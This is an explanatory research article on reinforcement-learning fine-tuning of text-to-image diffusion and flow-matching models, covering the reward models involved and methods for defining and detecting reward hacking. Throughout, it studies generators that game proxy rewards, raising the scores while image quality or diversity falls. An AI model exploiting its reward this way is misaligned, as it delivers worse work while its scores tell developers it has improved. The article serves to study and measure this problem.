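# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion image models, and whether training on several rewards reduces it

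## How is an image generator trained on a score that cannot be differentiated?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting model may still draw the wrong number of giraffes, misspell the words on a shop sign, or make a picture the user dislikes. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore added a second stage, in which the model makes pictures, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely.

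The base model is the generator before this second stage. The score is a proxy reward, a computable stand-in for the quality that people want. It may come from an object detector, a text reader or a neural network trained on people's choices between images. A generator can learn to raise the score while its images get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Several groups have tried to reduce it by training on more than one reward at once. Whether that can work depends on how the training uses a reward and what each reward measures.

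### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers take real images, mix in more and more Gaussian noise until nothing recognisable remains, and teach a network to undo the damage. Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and produces a slightly cleaner version $x_{T-1}$, then $x_{T-2}$, and so on down to the finished image $x_0$. In the common samplers each step is a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction:

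$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

$c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the set of network weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the predicted next image and $\sigma_t$ is a fixed amount of noise for that step. Most current models perform these steps on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decode it into pixels at the end.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. In flow matching, a noised image is a weighted average, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, of a real image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity $x_1-x_0$, which points from image to noise, and the generator follows it in reverse to turn noise into an image. Below, "diffusion model" covers both designs, except at the one point where the difference matters.

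### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that led to good outcomes and lowers the probability of others, so it requires the probability of each action. For a whole image, this probability is impractical to compute because countless paths through the noise can produce the same picture. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this as a reason why the methods that tune language models on human feedback could not be applied to diffusion models.

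The way round it is to count every denoising step as an action of its own. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the generation of one image as a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decisions:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c,t,x_t)$.
- The action is the next, less noisy image, $x_{t-1}$.
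- The policy, meaning the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the diffusion model's own distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step and zero after every earlier one.

The environment does nothing except make the chosen $x_{t-1}$ part of the next state. This setup is useful because each policy step is the Gaussian above, whose log-probability has an exact one-line formula.

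Black and colleagues call the resulting family of algorithms denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. Its basic form is the classic policy gradient. If $J$ is the average reward of the images that the model makes, then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

where the average runs over images that the current model has just produced. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the rest. The reason is simple. Average reward is the sum, over all possible denoising paths, of the path's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes the probabilities, while the reward of a given image stays what it was, so the derivative falls on the probabilities alone. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ then turns the result back into an average, which the algorithm can estimate by making pictures and scoring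 them. For a Gaussian step, following this gradient means shifting the prediction $\mu_\theta$ towards the random draw that actually occurred, and shifting it further the higher the final score.

The scorer can therefore be a black box. One reward in the first experiments was the image's file size after JPEG compression, which prompting cannot control because web captions rarely mention it. For another, a vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. Starting from Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO beat an older method, reward-weighted regression, on all three tasks compared (small files, large files and aesthetic quality). Reward-weighted regression repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own images and gives more weight to those with high scores.

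Two refinements became standard. Raw scores make a poor training signal because a mediocre image for an easy prompt can outscore an excellent one for a hard prompt. Black and colleagues therefore subtracted each prompt's running average score and divided by its running standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better the image scored than expected. The second refinement let them update the model several times on each batch of 256 images. After the first update, the images no longer come from the current model, so the formula needs a correction factor, which is the ratio of the new to the old probability of each step. It also needs a limit beyond which further change in that ratio no longer improves the training objective.

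### Backpropagating through the reward

When the scorer is itself a neural network, there is a more direct route. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the score. The second carries this signal back through the denoising steps to the weights. The resulting gradient shows directly how to improve each generated image, without the trial and error that a policy gradient needs to find which images score well.

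Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), runs most of a 40-step generation without tracking gradients, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the clean image from there and scores it. They chose late steps because predictions made before step 15 all received low scores, and the scores separated good images from bad only from about step 30. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pushed the gradient back through the entire sampling chain, a method they named DRaFT, but found that limiting it to the last step or last few steps worked better. Xu and colleagues reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable, whereas Clark and colleagues found that setting the most compute-efficient.

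DRaFT reached high values on the LAION aesthetic score, a rating of how attractive a picture is, more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Clark and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning discards useful information whenever a gradient is available. Reward backpropagation is still used on recent models. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) applies it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2, with a preference model as the reward.

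Backpropagating the reward into the generator requires $\partial r/\partial x_0$, but some of the most wanted rewards have no usable gradient. An object count is a whole number, so a small change to a pixel almost always leaves it the same, and the gradient is zero. The count jumps at the point where a fifth apple becomes detectable, and the gradient does not exist there. The number of misspelt letters behaves the same way. Policy gradients are the natural choice for such rewards, and a run that mixes an object counter with a preference model needs a method that can handle both.

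### Comparing images within a group

The policy-gradient method that most recent work uses is group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which came from language-model training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought it to flow-matching image generators. For each prompt the model makes a group of $G$ images, 24 in their experiments, and the advantage of image $i$ is its reward measured against the group:

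$$\hat A^i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of image $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four images for one prompt score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the denoising steps behind the first image more likely and those behind the last one less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update. If every image in a group scores the same, the group provides no training signal, even if all the images are failures.

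The update then maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i\hat A^i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A^i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $\rho_t^i$ is the ratio of new to old probability that DDPO already used: the probability that the current model takes step $t$ of image $i$, divided by the probability that the model that made the image would take it. The clipping comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm. For a good image, the objective stops growing once a step has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before; for a bad one, it stops growing once the ratio has dropped below $1-\varepsilon$. So no single batch can pull the model very far.

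The last term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for diverging from a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the frozen base model, and $\beta$ sets the price. Since both models take Gaussian steps with the same spread, the divergence has a closed form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{|\Delta t|}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^{2}\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

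where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities that the two networks predict, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\sigma_t$ the noise level. Apart from the weighting, this is the squared distance between the two predictions. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for object and text rewards and to 0.01 for a preference reward; whether the penalty prevents reward hacking or merely delays it is in dispute.

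A learned critic estimates the finished image's reward from a partly denoised latent. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) builds its critic from the diffusion model itself. With a critic, each denoising step can have its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every step of an image the same one. The critic's estimate also replaces the group average as the baseline, so groups are unnecessary, but this requires training a second network.

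### Why the sampler has to be random

These updates are harder to apply to flow-matching models. The usual sampler solves an ordinary differential equation, $\mathrm dx_t=v_t\,\mathrm dt$, so the same initial noise always produces the same image. This makes the ratio $\rho$ computationally intensive to calculate and limits exploration, since the model tries few alternatives to what it already does. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the work on flow models in online reinforcement learning as a search for tractable versions of these updates.

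Liu and colleagues replaced the equation with a stochastic one. At each step the sampler adds fresh noise and at the same time corrects the direction of travel, by exactly the amount that keeps the overall distribution of noisy images at every time $t$ what it was before:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

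Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\Delta t$ is negative because generation runs from $t=1$ down to 0. Each step is a Gaussian draw, as in DDPO, so the ratio and the KL penalty can be computed directly. With 40 steps, the images look the same as those of the original sampler. The noise level is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is a constant. At $a=0.1$ the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 gave no further improvement, and much larger values damaged the images so badly that all rewards fell to zero.

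A second change made training more than four times faster on all three tasks tested, with no loss of final reward. The model takes only 10 denoising steps per image during training and returns to 40 afterwards. The 10-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but they still differ enough in quality to be compared within the group. The scorer therefore judges rougher images during training than users see afterwards.

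### What the rewards measure

Most of the learned rewards start from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text, so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and measures how well an image fits its prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it to judge captions written for given images, and *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives the published formula, $2.5\cdot\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),0)$, for caption vector $\mathbf c$ and image vector $\mathbf v$. Many training runs use the bare cosine, so CLIP scores from two studies may differ by a factor of 2.5 because of this scaling alone.

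A small model computes the aesthetic score from CLIP's image vector. According to Black and colleagues, the model was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and most of the top-rated images were artworks. *ReNO* (2024) points out that the model does not take the prompt as an input, so it does not penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong animal.

Preference rewards try to capture overall judgement, prompt included. Their training data are human choices between images made for the same prompt.

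Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, made HPS v2 by fine-tuning CLIP on 645,090 such choices, and set aside another 153,000 for testing. Many later studies use the updated version, HPSv2.1. A team of 57 contractors with no special training in art made the choices. The training images came from four generators and a set of real photographs, and the test images added five more generators. Many of the prompts came from a public collection of user prompts. The word "artstation", the name of an art website, appears in 28.5% of that collection's entries, so the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts into plain sentences.

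PickScore also fine-tunes CLIP, but on the choices of people who were making pictures for their own purposes. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, put up a free web application, showed users two images per prompt and recorded which one they kept, which gave 583,747 training examples. The score is the inner product of the two CLIP vectors times a learned constant $T$:

$$s(x,y)=E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot T$$

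for prompt $x$ and image $y$.

ImageReward rests on a different network, BLIP, which mixes text and image features before it computes a score. Xu and colleagues had trained annotators rate images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then rank them, which yielded 136,892 pairs. For a better image $x_i$ and a worse image $x_j$ under prompt $T$ (here a text, not a constant), the training loss is

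$$-\log\sigma\big(f_\theta(T,x_i)-f_\theta(T,x_j)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. PickScore's loss comes to the same thing, with a half-and-half target for ties. Such training fixes only differences between images of the same prompt; one could add any constant to all the scores for a prompt and the loss would not change. That suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

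PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time on comparisons it had not been trained on, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the user had wanted. ImageReward matched human preferences 65.1% of the time on its own test set, about as often as its annotators agreed with one another. On a single pair of images, then, a preference reward is about as reliable as one other person's judgment. Rewards are more accurate when the two images differ widely in quality, and people also agree more often in those cases. The HPS annotators agreed in only 65% of comparisons between two similar versions of Stable Diffusion, but in 93% of comparisons between the newer version and GLIDE, a much weaker generator. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often ranks a prettier image above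 the one that CLIP scores higher, even though the prettier image sometimes follows the prompt less closely.

Verifiable rewards check one property by rule. GenEval began as a benchmark: Ghosh (2023), in *GenEval*, ran an object detector over generated images to test which objects are present, how many there are, where they stand and what colour they have. Its prompts are short and formulaic, such as a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign. To train on it, Liu and colleagues replaced the verdict of pass or fail with partial credit. For counting, the reward is one minus the relative error,

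$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for five apples and the detector finds three, the reward is $1-2/5=0.6$. For prompts about colour or position, a correct count earns part of the reward and the correct colour or position the rest.

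The text-rendering reward uses optical character recognition, OCR, on prompts that ask for a sign with given words on it:

$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

$N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the recognised text into the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that should read COFFEE but reads COFEE is missing one of six letters, so it scores $1-1/6\approx0.83$, while pure gibberish scores zero.

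The formulas for the GenEval and OCR rewards vary between papers. Liang and colleagues give a GenEval reward of 1 to an image that passes every check and 0 to any other, and they define the OCR reward as the share of requested characters that the text reader recognises. The software also changes, and *DreOPD* (2026) lists the version numbers of its text reader, PaddleOCR. Partial credit should help with hard prompts, where a strict rule would often give every image in a group zero, although GRPO also reached 96% on GenEval under the strict rule.

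### The results that made the method popular

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a freely available model, separately on each kind of reward. Its share of correct images on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest competitor in their comparison.

| GenEval task | Base model | After Flow-GRPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 100% | 99% |
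| Two objects | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Colours | 81% | 92% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% | 75% |
| Attribute binding | 52% | 86% | 61% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% | 84% |

Attribute binding means giving each of two objects its own colour. Nearly all the improvement was in relations and numbers, where the base model was weak. A run on the OCR reward raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%, and a run on PickScore raised that score from 21.72 to 23.31. Flow-GRPO also beat three other methods given the same number of images per step: supervised fine-tuning on the best image of each group, reward-weighted regression, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected image.

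These figures are mainly evidence that the optimiser works, because the test uses the same detector and style of prompt as the reward. But the model also generalised beyond its training prompts. After training on 60 object classes, it scored 90% on 20 unseen classes, up from 64%. After training on prompts with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly in 48% of cases, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

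Starting scores vary between studies even for the same base model. Liang and colleagues report only 20% on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before training. They had turned off classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, and this probably explains most of the difference from other studies. Gains are therefore safer to compare within a study than across studies.

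*DeFlowCritic* (2026) later applied similar training to larger generators, using GRPO with a learned critic that scores latents directly. It reports that scores on the GenEval2 benchmark rose from 19.1 to 25.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 21.4 to 28.5 for FLUX.1-dev. Before this training, both models score far lower on GenEval2 than on the original GenEval.

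## What counts as reward hacking in image generation, and how is it detected?

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95% on GenEval twice, once with the KL penalty and once without. They then generated images from a different set of prompts with both models and computed five scores that neither run had optimised. With the penalty, three of the scores were higher than the base model's and two were slightly lower. Without it, all five fell, and DeQA, a rating of image quality by a vision-language model, dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. Both models had the same GenEval score, so detecting reward hacking requires a measure other than the reward used in training.

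### The base model as the threshold

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition, which they adapt from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward and $R$ the true reward, meaning the quality that people actually want. Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average true reward of the images that a model $\pi$ makes. The proxy is hackable with respect to the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

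$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

In words, at least one of the models that do best on the proxy makes worse images, on average, than the base model did.

This is a property of the reward, and it concerns the best score any model could reach. Real training stops well short of that score, so a run on a hackable reward can still produce good images. For a particular trained model, Laidlaw and colleagues use a simpler test: reward hacking has occurred if the model was optimised for the proxy and its true reward is below the base model's. They chose this threshold, which excludes merely mediocre results, because below it the designer would have done better to keep the base model.

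Under this threshold, a run that improves and then declines counts as reward hacking only once quality falls below its starting point, even though the developer has been losing quality since the peak. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. Whether such a run counts as reward hacking therefore depends on which checkpoint researchers test, and many papers report the best one.

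Laidlaw and colleagues also set a condition that He and colleagues leave out. Before a reward can count as a proxy at all, it must correlate with the true reward on what the base model produces:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Without this condition, training a model on the negative of the true reward would count as hacking, though nobody would have mistaken that reward for a measure of quality. The same goes for the JPEG file sizes in the first DDPO experiments. The condition is also fairly mild, since it allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on images that the base model almost never makes. An earlier notion of an "unhackable" proxy was so strict that only a rescaled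 copy of the true reward satisfied it.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, define hacking for individual images. They assume each prompt has a set of acceptable images, and they count an image as hacked if at least one reward scores it above all of them while people would rate it below all of them. The two definitions can disagree because a model may improve on average and still produce some hacked images.

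Both definitions depend on the true reward, which no one can compute. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger and more robust reward model in its place. They did not train on this substitute because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

### Trade-offs, failed training and lost diversity

Rewards can conflict without reward hacking. When Ba and colleagues trained on the CLIP score alone, that score had risen by 7.3% after 400 steps, while the preference score HPS had fallen by 2.8%. They describe this as a conflict between objectives. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar mismatch in their own experiments and called it a direct manifestation of reward hacking. Under the formal definition, a fall in one score isn't enough to show reward hacking,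 because the true reward may still have risen. For example, someone who needs a legible shop sign may prefer a picture that is slightly duller but has readable text.

A useful test for reward hacking is whether the model could have reached the same reward with less loss of image quality. In Liu and colleagues' run with the KL penalty, the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 while ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. The run without the penalty lost far more quality and reached the same 95% on GenEval, so the extra loss was not necessary to achieve that score.

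Training can also fail without reward hacking, as it did when Liu and colleagues made the sampler too noisy. The proxy reward then falls along with everything else, rather than rising as it does in reward hacking. Several groups blur this distinction by calling both "collapse". Ba and colleagues followed one prompt through training, and human experts placed reward hacking caused by HPS at step 200. Yet the average HPS score for that prompt fell at every check, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. On that prompt at least, the generator was not successfully exploiting HPS, though another of the four rewards did rise.

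Researchers disagree most about whether a loss of diversity counts as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues count a loss of either quality or diversity. In their run on PickScore without a KL penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this "preference mode collapse" and classify it as a form of reward hacking. He and colleagues treat it as a consequence of hacking, made worse by reinforcement learning's tendency to settle on a few high-scoring outputs. Ba and colleagues' definition leaves diversity out, so under it, none of a hundred copies of one excellent picture would count as hacked.

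The formal definition also leaves out lost diversity, at least when $R$ rates one image at a time. $J$ is then an average over single images, so a model that always draws the best possible image maximizes it. Even a perfect reward would push towards that model, so lost diversity does not by itself show that the reward was a bad proxy. Below, "reward hacking" refers only to problems with image quality, and lost diversity is discussed separately.

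### Held-out metrics and the errors they share

Since the true reward is unavailable, most studies use held-out metrics, which are scores that training did not optimise. He and colleagues trained on GenEval or on text recognition, then computed the aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward, the CLIP score and HPSv3, a newer preference model. These scores can move in opposite directions. In the GenEval run without a KL penalty, HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 while the CLIP score rose slightly from 28.2 to 28.4, so checking only the CLIP score would not have revealed a problem.

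Held-out metrics also differ in how independent they are of training. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to help select which images incur the KL penalty. The generator is never trained to maximise these scores, but they still affect its training, so they are weaker evidence for GARDO than PickScore or HPSv3.

The larger problem is that different scorers share some errors. Suppose the trained reward and the held-out metric each equal true quality plus the same error. If training lowers quality by 1 point and raises that error by 3, both scores rise by 2, so the held-out metric wrongly indicates that the images improved.

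These reward models are likely to share some errors. PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic score all start from CLIP. Two pictures with the same CLIP image vector get the same aesthetic score, however different they look, but PickScore and HPS v2 retrain CLIP and can recover some of the distinctions it had lost. ImageReward has a different backbone, but like PickScore and HPS v2 it is trained on human comparisons, so all three can learn any tastes that the people making those comparisons shared.

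Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B on different rewards and tracked eight metrics. Janus-Pro generates an image token by token instead of denoising it, so the results are better evidence about the scorers than about diffusion training. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score, while object detection and the match to the prompt got worse. Training on an object detector did roughly the reverse. So a held-out metric of the same kind as the reward tends to rise with it, and a metric of another kind is a better check. But PickScore did not rise steadily under HPS training, even though the two scorers share a backbone and were trained on similar data, so a shared origin does not make scorers interchangeable. A metric of another kind can also miss reward hacking, because scorers of every kind often fail to penalise malformed objects.

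Liu and colleagues' PickScore run without a KL penalty did well on every held-out metric, which they thought was probably because those metrics resemble PickScore. An equally plausible explanation is that the individual images may really have been good. They all looked alike, but a metric that rates one image at a time cannot measure that.

Statistics of the training rewards do not solve the problem. Ba and colleagues tried the rewards' average, spread and KL divergence from a reference distribution. The averages differed greatly between prompts even at the same training step. The divergence jumped at step 200, where the experts had judged that hacking began, but it jumped for all four rewards at once, so it did not show which one was responsible.

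### Counting images instead of averaging scores

Averages have a further weakness. A large gain on a few images can hide a loss on many. Ba and colleagues therefore compare each image with its baseline image and count. For $N$ images and $K$ rewards, let $\mathbf R_i$ be the list of scores of image $i$ and $\mathbf R_{i,b}$ that of its baseline. The Joint Domination Rate and the Joint Collapse Rate are

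$$\mathrm{JDR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb 1(\mathbf R_i\succ\mathbf R_{i,b}),\qquad \mathrm{JCR}_K=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb 1(\mathbf R_{i,b}\succ\mathbf R_i)$$

Here $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sign $\succ$ means Pareto dominance, or being at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

Take five invented images and two rewards, A and B:

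| Image | A: base → trained | B: base → trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 9 | 5 → 9 | better on both |
| 2 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 6 | tied on A, better on B |
| 3 | 5 → 8 | 6 → 5 | mixed |
| 4 | 7 → 6 | 6 → 5 | worse on both |
| 5 | 6 → 5 | 7 → 6 | worse on both |
| Average | 5.6 → 6.8 | 5.8 → 6.2 | both averages rise |

Images 1 and 2 dominate their baselines, so $\mathrm{JDR}_2=2/5=40\%$. The baselines dominate images 4 and 5, so $\mathrm{JCR}_2$ is also 40%. Both averages went up, mostly because of image 1, but two of the five images got worse on every reward.

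The definition of the domination rate is slightly ambiguous about ties, such as the one for image 2. Ba and colleagues also describe the rate in words as the share of images that improve on all rewards, which would exclude image 2 and lower the rate to 20%. The difference hardly matters for learned scores with many decimals, but it would matter for an object count, where the trained model and the base model often get the same score.

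If training had changed nothing and the rewards were independent, each image would have an even chance of scoring higher on each reward, so $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ would be 25% and $\mathrm{JDR}_4$ about 6%. Both rates would be higher if the rewards tended to agree. The 48% that Ba and colleagues' method reached on two rewards is therefore less impressive than it would be if the chance rate were zero, and it isn't comparable with a rate over four rewards.

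The collapse rate has a serious flaw as a way to detect reward hacking. It counts only images that score worse on every reward, so it misses an image that exploits one of the listed rewards and scores higher on it. Ba and colleagues' figures show the effect. After training on HPS alone, 88% of images scored higher on HPS, so at most 12% could count as collapsed, and the actual rate over four rewards was 3.1%. Training on ICT, a measure of how fully an image contains what its prompt describes, gave a higher rate of 10.2%, even though Ba and colleagues report that HPS causes severe visual damage and ICT the mildest.

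The domination rate does better here, because a gain on one reward counts only if no other reward falls. It is weaker evidence when it is computed on the rewards used in training. $\mathrm{JDR}_2$ in that study covers ICT and the preference score HP, the two rewards kept until the end of training, so it largely shows that the optimisation worked. $\mathrm{JDR}_4$ adds CLIP and HPS, which were also trained on until they were removed. The formulas also allow held-out metrics, which would make the domination rate a real test, subject to the shared errors above.

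### Measuring diversity

To measure diversity, He and colleagues generate a group of images for one prompt and convert each into a vector $e_i$ with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}\right)$$

Diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance between images. If three images have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the diversity is 0.2. The base model's diversity, multiplied by 100, was 21.84, and GenEval training without a KL penalty reduced it to 15.6.

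A high value is not always good, because a generator could raise it by producing broken images that differ greatly from one another. When He and colleagues use diversity in training, they guard against this by letting it amplify only the advantages of images that already scored above their group's average. The measure also misses any differences that DINOv3's features don't capture.

Chen and colleagues vary the prompt instead. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four aspects: the identity of the people shown, artistic style, layout, and photographic tone. Each prompt specifies an attribute, and each aspect has its own measure, such as how many artistic styles the outputs cover. This differs from variation between seeds, because a model might draw every requested style faithfully and still give the same picture each time for any one prompt. A model that produces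 its usual glossy rendering when asked for minimalism has failed the prompt, so DivGenBench partly measures what anyone would call reward hacking.

### Asking people

Human comparison comes closest to the true reward. Ban and colleagues put their models on the Arena leaderboard, where users see two images without knowing which models made them and vote for one. FLUX.2-dev scored 1133 ± 14 points before training and 1202 ± 13 after. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 69 points means the trained model would win about 60% of direct comparisons.

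Votes are slow and expensive to collect, and detecting a small effect takes many of them. The same group's gain on another generator, Ideogram 4, was about 20 points, which means winning 53% of comparisons. Distinguishing that from an even split takes over a thousand votes, far too many to collect at every checkpoint of a run.

People also judge images by what catches the eye. Ban and colleagues found that a reward model trained on about 5 million such votes was still largely insensitive to whether an image contained every requested object, because the votes carry little information about this. A voter who sees one image from each model also cannot tell that one of the models always produces the same image.

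### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about thousands of images more cheaply than a person can. Ba and colleagues tested three such models as detectors of reward hacking on 200 samples labelled by experts. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the samples, Qwen3-VL-32B on 87.5% and GLM-4.5V on 84.0%.

With 200 samples, the margin of error is four or five percentage points either way, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. How informative the agreement is also depends on the share of images that are free of hacking. If nine in ten were, a judge that never reported hacking would score 90%.

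More importantly, the judges' instructions include sample images and descriptions of the damage that each of the four rewards causes, so the test measures how well they recognise known patterns. This ability is useful because Ba and colleagues found that a given reward produces much the same damage under different training methods. For a new reward, however, someone would first have to notice the damage and then provide new examples.

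Ban and colleagues likewise build detectors for exploits they have already seen, after reviewing 205 failures of an earlier model by hand. The judge can detect some exploits from a single image. Others, such as a drift towards photographic realism, are a matter of degree, so the judge compares the image with the base model's image for the same prompt, in both orders. A separate check skips prompts where the user asked for the supposed fault.

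Vision-language models can disagree about which of two images is better. Ban and colleagues trained Ideogram 4 with an existing recipe that combines a preference reward with a checklist of the prompt's contents, then compared it with the base model on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model in 40.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 57.9%. When PickScore was the preference reward, their preferences reversed, with Gemini choosing the trained model in 52.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 45.1%. Chance alone could shift a win rate by about three points. Whether these models are worse than the base model, and so count as hacked, therefore depends entirely on the choice of judge. The judges agreed on larger improvements. Both preferred the final FLUX.2-dev model, with win rates between 57% and 66%, in line with the human votes.

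Vision-language models now supply rewards as well as judge results, so the rewards and the judges can share errors. In Ban and colleagues' system, the preference reward, the checklist judge and the exploit detectors all run on Qwen3.6-27B. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mainly of language models, that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots, and that a model and its evaluator can come to share blind spots during training. Ban and colleagues tested with judges from other developers. GPT-5.4 had no part in the training, but Gemini models had written the checklists and filtered the training prompts, so the Gemini judge is less independent.

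## What do generators produce when they exploit a reward?

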